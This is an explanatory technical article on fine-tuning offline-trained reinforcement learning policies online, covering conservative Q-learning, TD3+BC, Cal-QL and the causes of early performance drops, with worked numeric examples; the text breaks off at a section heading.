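# Fine-tuning offline-trained reinforcement learning policies online: relaxing caution without losing performance or safety

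## From a fixed dataset to self-collected experience

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well things went), and adjusts its behavior. In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset recorded earlier, perhaps from human operators, a hand-written controller or a previous training run. The offline form suits problems where a bad trial costs money or breaks something.

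A fixed dataset limits how good an offline-trained policy can get, so practitioners often let the policy keep learning after deployment, which is called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. Offline training deliberately keeps the policy close to what the data cover, but the policy has to move away from the data to improve. When it does, performance often falls below its starting level before rising above it. Whoever deploys the policy may want fast improvement, no early drop in performance, or no breach of a safety limit, and a method that achieves one of these can fail at the others.

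### A robot, a peg and the basic terms

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a Franka robot arm to fit a plastic block with pegs into the holes of a frame. The arm took ten commands a second, based on images from two wrist cameras and readings of its own position. The dataset held about 17,000 steps recorded during an earlier training run, so it included both clumsy attempts and good ones. A policy trained on those steps alone succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of practice on the real robot, it succeeded in all 20.

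The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the peg, the state is the camera images and joint sensor readings, and the action is a small movement of the gripper. Suppose the reward is 1 when the peg is fully inserted and 0 otherwise. One step of experience, $(s, a, r, s')$, is called a transition.

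A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The policy that produced the dataset, or the mixture of policies if there were several, is the behavior policy. The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an insertion 50 steps away (five seconds for this arm) is worth about 0.6 now, so faster insertions score higher.

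Most of what follows turns on the critic, or Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is a neural network's estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy. The critic learns largely from its own later estimates. For each transition, the training program computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s'),$$

and the gap between $y$ and the present estimate $Q(s,a)$ is the temporal-difference error. Say the critic values a certain nudge of the gripper at 0.50, the nudge earns no reward, and the critic values the next position at 0.60. The target is 0.99 × 0.60, or 0.594, the error is 0.094, and training moves the estimate up. The bar over $Q$ marks the target network, a copy of the critic that trails behind the original. Without that delay every update would also shift the target it was aiming at.

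The program stores transitions in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it for training. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. A high ratio gets more learning out of each minute of robot time, but it also encourages overestimated values. Zhou and colleagues used a ratio of four and countered the overestimation by using ten critics instead of one and normalizing the network's layers.

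The usual online learner in this literature is soft actor-critic (SAC). It alternates between training the critic as above and moving the policy (the actor) toward the distribution

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right),$$

so that actions with higher estimated value become more likely. As Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, explain, the entropy parameter $\tau$ sets how much the agent explores: a large $\tau$ spreads the choices out, a small one concentrates them on the best-looking action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists SAC among the off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that some other policy chose. On the face of it, then, one could fill the replay buffer with the 17,000 peg transitions, switch the robot off, and let SAC run.

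### Why fixed data overrates untried actions

That generally works badly, and *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to a mismatch in the target. The critic trains on actions from the dataset, but the target uses the critic's value for an action $a'$ chosen by the current policy. Where the two differ, the critic has to extrapolate, and its estimates can be too high or too low. These errors would be harmless if they averaged out, but the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so it favors those the critic overestimates.

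In the gripper example, the recorded move in some position might have a true value of 0.5, which the critic estimates about right. Ten other tilts that never appear in the data are each worth 0.3, but the critic's estimates for them range from 0.1 to 0.6. The policy learns to prefer the tilt estimated at 0.6, and the next round of targets carries that 0.6 back to earlier positions. The background section of *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how this bias compounds and can make learning collapse completely. Even good data do not prevent this. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) points to earlier work in which standard off-policy algorithms produced diverging values when run on an expert's trajectories.

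Online training automatically corrects the overestimate. The robot tries the tilt, the peg jams, no reward arrives, and the estimate falls. Offline training can't make this correction because the robot never gets to test the tilt.

Kumar and colleagues add that during offline training the error concerns only unfamiliar actions, because the targets never query the critic at a state outside the dataset. The policy encounters unfamiliar states when it runs in the environment.

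### Two ways to make a policy cautious

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, makes the critic pessimistic. In the simple form that Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, use, the critic minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

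where $D$ is the dataset. The last term is the ordinary squared temporal-difference error. The bracket after $\alpha$ pushes values down on the actions the policy would choose and up on the actions in the data. If policy and data agree, the two pushes cancel. The further the policy drifts toward untried tilts of the gripper, the more those tilts lose in estimated value.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's expected value under this critic is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the critic may still overestimate an individual action that is common in the data. Leaving out the upward push gives a bound for every action but lowers the estimates. The $\alpha$ that the proof requires shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound does not limit how far the estimates can fall below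 the true values, and researchers are still working on this problem. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026), for instance, replaces the one-step target with a multi-step one to reduce excessive pessimism.

The other common remedy leaves the critic's training alone and holds back the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from TD3, an online actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ for each state, and add a behavior-cloning term, that is, a reward for imitating the data. Written as a loss to minimize, the TD3+BC objective for the actor is

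$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[-\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) + \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q(s,a)| \text{ over the data}}.$$

The policy is still trained to maximize $Q$, but its objective subtracts the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. Dividing $Q$ by its mean absolute value is necessary because the distance has a fixed range, while the size of $Q$ depends on the scale of the task's rewards. Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha$ to 2.5. Performance on some tasks began to suffer at $\alpha = 1$, where imitation dominates, and at $\alpha = 4$, where maximizing $Q$ dominates.

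A larger $\alpha$ means more caution in CQL but less in TD3+BC. *Improving TD3-BC* puts the weight on the cloning term, so a larger value again means more caution.

The more important difference between the remedies is what the online phase has to undo. CQL produces a critic whose values are too low, possibly by a lot. With TD3+BC, an explicit penalty still ties the policy to actions in the dataset, some of them mediocre. SAC has neither the pessimistic term nor the cloning term, so switching from CQL to SAC after pretraining removes the whole safeguard at the first online step.

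### The two-phase protocol and its test tasks

Nearly all experiments follow the same plan. Researchers first train a policy and critic offline on the dataset for a set number of updates. The agent then collects its own transitions in the environment the data came from. According to Zhou and colleagues, the same offline algorithm usually keeps running with few changes, now on a mixture of old and new data. Researchers measure the current policy's performance at intervals.

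Most of the environments come from D4RL, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its tasks all run in simulation, a compromise they made because nobody can evaluate a new policy on real equipment in a way that others can repeat cheaply. Most fine-tuning results come from four families of tasks.

| Family | Task | Source of the data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze to a goal | A trained walking policy that follows a planner's waypoints | Sparse: 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 |
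| Kitchen | Use a robot arm on a microwave, kettle, light and cabinets | Human demonstrations | Sparse: 1 for each of four subtasks |
| Adroit | Use a 24-joint hand to twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball | 25 human demonstrations per task, or larger sets derived from trained policies | Sparse, in the benchmark's own classification |
| Locomotion | Make a simulated hopper, walker or "half-cheetah" run | Random, half-trained and expert policies | Dense: some reward at every step |

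*Subwords as Skills* (2023) counts a Kitchen subtask only if the robot completes it in the correct order, for a maximum of 4. Sparse rewards make a policy brittle because a gripper that closes a centimetre too early loses the whole reward, while a slightly worse gait only slows a runner a little. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues suspect some early loss of performance is unavoidable on such tasks.

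The datasets also differ greatly in size. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) lists 1,000,000 transitions for each AntMaze set, 5,000 for the human pen demonstrations and 3,680 for the Kitchen set in which a person performs every subtask in order. Another Kitchen set, "mixed", contains no complete solution, so the agent has to assemble one from pieces. AntMaze, Adroit, Kitchen and locomotion tasks are still in use, and all appear in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026).

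To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale returns:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 100 represents the estimated maximum in AntMaze and Kitchen, but in locomotion it represents the performance of one SAC agent, which other agents can exceed. Fujimoto and Gu, for example, report 112 on one of the hopper datasets.

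### Three measures that can disagree

Imagine a pretrained policy that scores 60 on a task where the best possible score is 100. It then learns online for ten rounds, with these invented results:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

By final score this is a success, 95 against 60.

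Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall from the optimum over the whole online period. Nakamoto and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi^k}(s)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi^k}$ the value of the policy in round $k$. Applied to the scores in the table, the sum is 330. Leaving the pretrained policy untouched would have cost 40 a round, or 400, so learning paid off, but only just. The break-even point comes at round 8, and anyone who stopped at round 5 would have done better not to start. A plodding method that gained two points a round would finish at only 80 and yet have a lower regret, 290.

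Wang and colleagues measure the worst relative drop instead:

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the performance of the pretrained policy and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the returns collected online. Here it is (10 − 60)/60, a loss of 83 percent. Their example of a place where this number matters is the heating and cooling of a hospital, where patients cannot sit through a bad week for the sake of better energy use next month.

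The measure also has weaknesses. A minimum taken over single episodes depends on luck, and on a task where the return is either 0 or 1, a single failure gives a drop of 100 percent, so the returns need averaging first. Fujimoto and Gu found that offline-trained policies vary widely from one test episode to the next, much more than policies trained online, so a respectable baseline $p_0$ can include some very poor runs. All three measures use only reward, so they don't show whether the arm presses on the frame with more than the permitted force.

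Most papers report final scores, which don't show the dip. The peg result, for example, gives only the start and end of the curve, 13 of 20 and 20 of 20. Wang and colleagues complain that most progress in the field has been in learning efficiency, while agents still lose performance early on. Fujimoto and Gu made a related complaint in 2021 about offline benchmarks, for which researchers usually reported only the mean value of the final policy.

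Zhou and colleagues distinguish between unlearning and forgetting after such a drop. Unlearning is a fall in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover. Forgetting destroys what pretraining achieved, to the point where recovery becomes nearly impossible. In one of their Kitchen experiments, with the offline data removed, CQL showed forgetting, falling to almost no successes and staying there. Cal-QL, the variant of CQL by Nakamoto and colleagues, also fell but recovered, though it struggled to get past its starting level. The agent in the invented curve above unlearns but does not forget, although nobody could have told this from the score of 10 at round 2 alone.

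## Why performance falls when online learning begins

Researchers have proposed several causes for the dip, and most of them lead the critic to rate a worse action above a good one. The policy then switches to the worse action because it is trained to favor highly rated ones.

The order of the critic's values matters more here than their size. In SAC's formula, adding the same constant to every $Q(s,a)$ in a state leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities have to sum to 1. A critic can therefore be badly wrong in every state and still yield a good policy, provided its errors are similar for all actions. To make this exact, write the estimate as the true value plus an error, $Q(s,a) = Q^{\text{true}}(s,a) + e(s,a)$. If action $a$ is better than action $b$, the critic ranks $b$ above $a$ whenever

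$$e(s,b) - e(s,a) > Q^{\text{true}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{true}}(s,b).$$

The left-hand side is how much the errors favor $b$, and the right-hand side is the real advantage of $a$. If the pretrained policy performs well, the errors on the actions it uses are mostly similar enough to keep those actions in the right order. Online learning changes these errors unevenly because each new transition mainly affects the estimate for the action just taken. The order can therefore become wrong during learning even if every correction moves an estimate toward its true value.

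### Values on too low a scale

In a state with two actions whose true values are 10 and 6, pessimistic offline training might leave the critic's estimates at 2 and 1. Both estimates are far too low, but they rank the actions correctly, so the policy chooses the better one. If the agent then tries the worse action once online, and the update moves its estimate halfway to the true value, that estimate rises from 1 to 3.5. The worse action now ranks first because the better action's estimate is still 2.

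The mistake also tends to persist, because the policy becomes less likely to try the action that would correct it. With an entropy parameter of 1, SAC would choose the good action 73 percent of the time at the start and 18 percent after that one update. Two more trials of the worse action raise its estimate to 4.75 and then to about 5.4, and the chance of choosing the good action falls to 6 and then 3 percent. A single trial of the good action would raise its estimate to 6 and restore the correct ranking. In practice, old data in the replay buffer soften the effect, because the program keeps updating the good action's estimate from recorded transitions.

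Nakamoto and colleagues looked for this pattern in a simulated pick-and-place task with image observations, a distracting object and a reward only for success. They pretrained agents with four offline methods: CQL, TD3+BC, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and AWAC. IQL avoids using the critic to estimate the value of actions missing from the data, while AWAC imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those to which the critic assigns high values. All four agents started online learning at a normalized return of around 0.5. The TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC agents then improved slowly, while the CQL agent lost its initial skill and needed a lot of interaction to regain it.

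During pretraining, CQL's values, averaged over the dataset, were far below the true ones. They jumped when fine-tuning began at step 50,000, and the success rate recovered during the same period in which they moved into the true range. This is what the scale explanation predicts, but it is modest evidence because it comes from one diagnostic task, and both curves might have risen simply because the agent was collecting better data. Cal-QL provides a stronger test by changing the scale deliberately. It stops pushing an estimate down once the estimate falls below the value of a reference policy. In the example above, an estimate of at least 6 for the good action would have kept the worse action from overtaking it.

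In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) identify two further problems with CQL's values. The penalty on untried actions has no lower limit, so the values of those actions can keep falling as offline training continues. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, CQL's values and their slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods after the same number of iterations. The actor learns by following these slopes uphill, so very steep ones can cause large, erratic changes in the policy.

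Their other objection is that training on failed attempts may leave the critic ranking actions in the wrong order before the first online step. CQL raises the critic's values for recorded actions relative to the policy's own, even when the recorded ones come from failures. In two of Choi and Xu's robot tasks, about 80 percent of the offline data came from failed attempts.

Low value estimates can also persist after the dip. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) compares a critic pretrained offline with one from SAC trained online to convergence. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the pretrained critic still underestimated values outside the data. An agent seldom takes actions it rates poorly, so it collects little evidence to correct those ratings. This error limits later improvement but does not necessarily cause an early drop in performance.

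### Overestimates at states missing from the data

Pessimistic offline training directly lowers values only at states in the dataset, but the agent will reach other states once it runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two states. The numbers that follow are invented and do not come from their work.

In state $s_0$, action $a_0$ is worth 5, and the critic's estimate is correct. Action $a_1$ earns nothing immediately and leads to $s_1$, a state missing from the dataset, where the agent can earn 2. Offline training has never updated the critic at $s_1$, so its estimate there is still an arbitrary initial value, say 9. The critic's estimate for $a_1$ is 3, so the pretrained policy correctly chooses $a_0$.

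Then the agent explores and takes $a_1$. The target for that action is 0.99 × 9, or 8.91, and a halfway update moves the estimate from 3 to 5.96. Now $a_1$ ranks above $a_0$, so the agent keeps returning to $s_1$, collecting about 2 instead of 5. Each visit lowers the inflated value at $s_1$, from 9 to 5.5, 3.75 and 2.88, and the estimate for $a_1$ follows with a delay, from 5.96 to 5.70 and 4.71. After three episodes the order is right again. A real task can have many such states, some several steps deep, so the correction can take much longer.

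Wang and colleagues also looked for overestimation in trained agents. They pretrained policies with InAC, an offline algorithm whose target policy gives zero probability to any action the behavior policy never takes. InAC therefore avoids actions without data, but nothing corrects the critic's values for them. The researchers saved this critic and fine-tuned the policy with SAC for 10,000 steps, by which point performance had generally fallen. They then used the saved critic to rate the new policy's actions in 1,000 states from the dataset. SAC had shifted the policy toward actions that the saved critic rated higher than the pretrained policy's actions. When InAC itself continued online, the policy generally did not shift this way.

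So the agent pursued actions with inflated initial values at the time of the dip. But the test used states from the dataset, so it is more direct evidence for overestimation of untried actions than for overestimation of unseen states, which Wang and colleagues call a likely cause.

### Why estimates can be both too low and too high

Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to values that are too low, while Wang and colleagues attribute it to values that are too high. Both can be right because one critic can make both errors in different places. CQL's guarantee against overestimation covers only the average over the policy's actions at states in the dataset, so values can still be too high for individual actions or at other states.

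Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measured the errors on locomotion tasks. They let each pretrained policy act with some added noise, compared the critic's estimates with the returns that actually followed, and computed

$$\frac{Q^{\text{estimated}} - Q^{\text{true}}}{Q^{\text{true}}}.$$

They subtracted the same figure for an ordinary SAC agent from this. CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated the values of the state-action pairs they encountered online, despite their caution. EDAC, which uses an ensemble of critics for its pessimism, underestimated them considerably. Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's values were far below the true ones, but they averaged over the offline dataset and used a different kind of task, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

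Both errors can reverse the ranking of actions. In the scale example, the good action's error stays at −8, while one trial changes the worse action's error from −5 to −2.5. The difference between the errors grows from 3 to 5.5, which exceeds the good action's real advantage of 4, so the worse action ranks higher. In the two-state example, the good action has no error, and the worse action, truly worth 1.98, acquires an error of +3.98. This exceeds the good action's real advantage of 3.02, so the worse action again ranks higher.

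Zhang and colleagues also measured order directly, using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation unrelated to SAC's entropy parameter. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau_{\text{Kendall}} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Estimates of 2 and 1 for true values of 10 and 6 get a perfect score of 1 because they are in the right order, even though both are far too low. After the update raises the second estimate to 3.5, the order is reversed and the score is −1. CQL, TD3+BC and EDAC all scored well below an online SAC agent of comparable performance.

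This is good evidence that offline critics rank experience poorly, but it doesn't quite measure the ranking that the policy update uses. Zhang and colleagues compared state-action pairs from the same stretch of an episode, so their score shows whether the critic ranks better moments above worse ones. The policy update depends on how the critic ranks different actions in the same state.

Removing the caution did not fix the critic learned offline. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the pessimistic term or the constraint at the start of fine-tuning, CQL and EDAC still improved only slowly on average, and TD3+BC ended up well below its starting level. The averages cover 12 pretrained policies, from three simulated bodies with four datasets each.

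Another result from Wang and colleagues fits the idea that overestimating and underestimating returns both do harm. In experiments with several critics, they compared the critics' estimates with the pretrained policy's actual return. As the estimates went from too high to too low, fine-tuning performance rose and then fell, and it was better when the estimates were closer to the actual return.

### The downward spiral

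Zhou and colleagues found that when an agent discards its offline data at the start of fine-tuning, pessimism about untried actions can spread to the policy's own good actions. They call this process a downward spiral.

Suppose the critic values a familiar step on the way to a goal at 0.80. The robot takes the step and lands slightly off the recorded route, where pessimistic training has left a value of 0.10. No reward arrives yet, so the target is the discounted value, 0.099, and an update that goes halfway cuts the estimate from 0.80 to about 0.45. On the next pass, the preceding step gets a target of 0.445, and its value drops from 0.81 to 0.63. The low value has now reduced the estimates for two earlier steps, although the robot has not failed at anything. These numbers are again invented, but the order of events follows Zhou and colleagues' explanation.

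If CQL or Cal-QL keeps running online, its penalty also lowers the values of unfamiliar actions further. In the scale example, a trial raised the value of the worse action, whereas here the algorithm lowers the value of the good one because it keeps updating the policy's own actions. An action it has not updated can then end up with the highest value.

Zhou and colleagues tested the role of old data by fine-tuning Cal-QL on the "partial" version of the Kitchen task with 0, 5, 10 or 25 percent offline data in each training batch. With less offline data, performance dropped and the average value on the offline data diverged. The temporal-difference error also grew on the offline data, but it stayed small on the newly collected data in all four settings.

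A small error on new data shows only that the critic's estimates are close to its own targets. In the example, a critic that has lowered its estimate from 0.80 to 0.099 has an error of zero, so an engineer who watched only the error during fine-tuning would see nothing wrong.

CQL and IQL showed a similar pattern, and Cal-QL diverged the least of the three. In runs without offline data, values fell at the start of fine-tuning and recovered only after the policy had lost its performance. IQL, like CQL, dropped to nearly zero success on Kitchen and did not recover.

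The IQL result shows that deliberate pessimism can't be the only cause. IQL doesn't push down the values of untried actions as CQL does, yet its values also fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute the common problem to distribution shift, the mismatch between the old data and the new. Their test fits that explanation but can't separate the possible reasons why old data help. A batch with 25 percent offline data contains more successful transitions and more familiar states, and it also helps the critic retain its earlier values.

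Freezing the policy while the critic adjusts may not prevent the dip. Zhou and colleagues tried it in six environments with their own method, warm-start RL, which begins fine-tuning on a small set of transitions from the pretrained policy. They trained only the critic for 10,000 or 30,000 steps, and performance still fell when they unfroze the policy. They consider this unsurprising, since the policy then has to adapt to unfamiliar states and a changed critic. Another reason is probably that a frozen policy mostly collects data about its own actions, so the critic learns little about the other actions the policy could shift towards once it is unfrozen.

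### Exploration noise and shared network features

In both worked examples, the trouble starts when the agent tries something other than its best-known action. Wang and colleagues tested whether exploring less would help by fixing SAC's entropy parameter, either at its value from offline training or at a small constant, 0.01, instead of letting the algorithm adjust it. Neither setting reduced the dip or did better than automatic adjustment.

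Random exploration is therefore a poor explanation for the whole fall. It can produce the first misleading transition, but once the critic ranks the wrong action first, the agent will choose that action even with very little randomness. Reducing the entropy parameter had slightly more effect on InAC, which stays close to the data. Its losses shrank slightly, but its final improvement shrank significantly. The timing of a deviation probably matters too. Wang and colleagues point out that an unusual action early in an episode can take the agent into a region where the pretrained policy does badly for all the remaining steps, while one near the end affects only the few steps left.

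Changes in shared features are a different kind of cause. A neural network uses the same internal features for many states, so an update for one state also changes the output for others. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the critics' values on the offline data drifted even in the runs that never trained on those data. A lookup table would not have drifted this way, because training on new entries leaves the old ones unchanged.

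It is much less certain whether such drift causes the dip. Wang and colleagues list representation collapse, the loss of useful internal features, among the main hypotheses in the literature, but their experiments do not isolate its effect. Some of the work they cite is on language models, and found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers more than the lower ones.

Evidence also suggests that some forgetting is harmless. Zhou and colleagues measured how far fine-tuned policies had moved from the pretrained one. On the offline data, the distance grew for CQL, Cal-QL and warm-start RL, although warm-start RL recovered much faster than the other two. On the states the agent met online, the warm-start RL policy stayed much closer to the pretrained one than the CQL and Cal-QL policies did. An AntMaze dataset covers almost the entire maze, but fine-tuning has one goal, so an agent can forget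 how to act in a far corner without performing worse. Drift on offline data is therefore a poor warning sign unless the agent still visits the states where it occurs.

Performance might dip even without these errors, because training can pass through worse policies before reaching a better one. Wang and colleagues blended a near-optimal starting policy with the policy SAC eventually reached, in varying proportions. A 70:30 mixture scored below 0.3 on the normalized scale, close to random behavior. The score came near the optimum again only when SAC's final policy made up more than about 80 percent of the mixture. With a weaker starting policy, trained on medium-quality data, no mixture scored below 0.3.

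SAC doesn't have to follow the straight line between the two policies, so this experiment doesn't prove that every path has a dip in performance. Wang and colleagues think the losses they observed were larger than learning requires. Zhou and colleagues, however, extend their point about brittle sparse-reward tasks and argue that no method that discards its offline data can avoid an early loss across all environments and datasets.

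### How protective algorithms compare

Wang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms prevent the drop in performance. They started from near-optimal policies trained on the D4RL expert datasets and averaged results over 15 runs per algorithm. They ran the protective methods with the settings from the original papers. Three of these methods protect in different ways.

- Policy Expansion (PEX) keeps a fixed copy of the pretrained policy and trains a second policy next to it. At each step the critic's values set the odds of using one policy's action or the other's.
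- PROTO adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy.
- The third method trains ten critics with CQL offline and switches to SAC updates online.

Each of them lost performance in at least one of the two environments. PEX is the most instructive case because it keeps the pretrained policy but relies on the critic to decide when to use it. If the critic ranks actions in the wrong order, PEX will select the worse action while the better one is still available. This is an inference from how PEX works, as the experiment did not trace the cause for each algorithm.

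In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the starting policy by training InAC on three datasets of different quality for each of three simulated bodies. They then fine-tuned the policies with unprotected SAC. On the half-cheetah, better starting policies lost more performance. On the other two bodies, every agent fell to near-random performance before recovering. These results show that a good start offers little protection. They don't show that good policies are more fragile, because if all agents fall to about the same low level, the best one necessarily falls furthest. All the fine-tuned agents eventually outperformed a SAC agent without pretraining.

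When three offline algorithms, InAC, IQL and AWAC, kept making their cautious updates online, they avoided most of the drop in performance but learned more slowly.

| Algorithm during fine-tuning | Source of caution | Early performance | Later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | Severe loss | Largest overall |
| PEX | Fixed copy of the pretrained policy | Loss in at least one of two environments | Faster than InAC |
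| PROTO | Penalty for leaving an earlier policy | Loss in at least one of two environments | Not ranked |
| CQL with ten critics, then SAC | Pessimism offline, ensemble throughout | Loss in at least one of two environments | Not ranked |
| InAC | Policy limited to actions the data support | Mostly stable | Best of the three offline algorithms, but often slow |
| AWAC | Weighted imitation of recorded actions | Mostly stable | Slow |
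| IQL | Avoids values of unrecorded actions | Mostly stable, but less so than InAC and AWAC | Slow |

In a couple of environments, SAC finished far ahead of all three offline algorithms despite its early losses. InAC was the safer choice when the starting policy was near-optimal, but SAC did better when that policy had much room to improve. Wang and colleagues' own algorithm, Automatic Jump-Start, tries to combine the two by letting a cautious guide policy control the first part of each episode.

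The comparison used only simulated locomotion tasks, where rewards are dense, and tested the three protective methods in only two environments. Careful tuning might have helped some of these methods, but Wang and colleagues left the settings alone because tuning would require repeated trials on the real system.

### Why a good offline score is not enough

A high score after offline training does not mean that online fine-tuning will be safe. In *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024) tampered with an offline dataset so that performance stayed intact during offline training but dropped significantly during online fine-tuning. Testing the policy at the end of offline training would not have revealed the problem.

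The attack works because a performance test covers only the actions the policy currently chooses. The critic's values for other actions don't affect the score until learning resumes, when they help determine how the policy changes. Policies paired with different critics can therefore perform equally well at first but change very differently during fine-tuning.

This also happens without any tampering. In Nakamoto and colleagues' pick-and-place task, four methods started from about the same return, and only CQL lost its initial skill. Nakamoto and colleagues also cite earlier results in which the more effective offline methods tended to produce policies that fine-tuned worse, even on the same task.

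## Calibrating conservative value estimates

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) keeps CQL's pessimism but sets a lower limit on the value estimates, equal to the estimated return of the policy that collected the data. Nakamoto and colleagues designed it to fix a failure they had seen in CQL, whose critic can begin online learning with values so low that a poor action looks good after one trial. Raising every estimate to its true value would also prevent this, but the true values aren't known in advance, and the return of the data-collecting policy is much easier to estimate.

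### The calibrated objective

Let $\mu$ be a reference policy and $V^{\mu}(s)$ its true value in state $s$. A critic for the learned policy $\pi$ is calibrated with respect to $\mu$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \ge V^{\mu}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the dataset.}$$

In practice, $\mu$ is the behavior policy. CQL's pessimism is meant to keep the learned policy's estimated value below its true value, so the estimate should fall between the true values of the two policies.

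Cal-QL changes only the part of CQL's penalty that pushes values down:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\, V^{\mu}(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

While $Q(s,a)$ is above $V^{\mu}(s)$, this is ordinary CQL. Below it, the maximum equals $V^{\mu}(s)$, which doesn't depend on the critic, so the downward push stops. The upward push on recorded actions continues. For a single action, the slope of the bracket with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is

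$$\pi(a|s) - \pi_{\beta}(a|s) \ \text{ above the floor}, \qquad -\pi_{\beta}(a|s) \ \text{ below it},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behavior policy, and training moves the estimate against the slope. Suppose the policy chooses some gripper movement 90 percent of the time, and this movement makes up 60 percent of the recorded actions in that state. Above the floor, the penalty lowers its estimate with a force of 0.3α. Below the floor, it raises the estimate with a force of 0.6α.

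The temporal-difference error also affects the estimate, so α has to be large for the floor to hold. Nakamoto and colleagues say that a large α is enough when the critic is stored as a lookup table. With a neural network, the floor is not guaranteed for every state and action, but in their experiments it held on average over the states in the dataset.

If an action never appears in the data, its estimate is not pushed up or down once it is below the floor. The estimate could therefore stay near $V^{\mu}(s)$ even if the action is worth much less. The published code reduces this risk by applying the floor only to actions sampled from the policy. It also samples random actions from the whole action range and keeps pushing their values down without a floor.

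### Where the reference value comes from

The simplest reference value is the recorded return from a given step to the end of its episode. If the peg went in 50 steps later, the floor at that step is about 0.6, and if the attempt failed, it is 0. These values are computed from the rewards without a critic, so they contain no extrapolation error.

These floors are noisy because, as *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) points out, each is estimated from a single trajectory. For example, if the behavior policy succeeds half the time from some state, the state's value is 0.5, ignoring discounting, but the recorded floor is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. If the learned estimate is 0.3, the floor of 1 stops the downward push and the floor of 0 lets it continue, so the push is halved on average. A floor at the true value of 0.5 would have stopped it completely, since the estimate is already lower than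 that.

A network trained to predict the recorded returns smooths out the noise in them. Nakamoto and colleagues tried this on the Kitchen tasks, and performance barely changed. Some datasets need a learned reference because their episodes stop before a terminal state, so the recorded rewards don't give the full return. For the locomotion data, Nakamoto and colleagues trained a separate critic to estimate the behavior policy's values, using the next recorded action in its targets. Zhou and colleagues left Cal-QL out of their locomotion experiments because they lacked usable returns, and pretrained with CQL instead.

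When online learning begins, Cal-QL keeps the same objective and trains on a mixture of offline and online transitions. Offline data made up a quarter of each batch in Kitchen and half in the other main task families. The code attaches a return to every transition in a batch, so returns from new episodes presumably serve as floors too, and these should rise as the agent improves. The penalty stays on during online learning, and Nakamoto and colleagues weakened it only in the pick-and-place task, from α = 5 to 0.5, for both CQL and Cal-QL.

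### A floor at the reference policy's level

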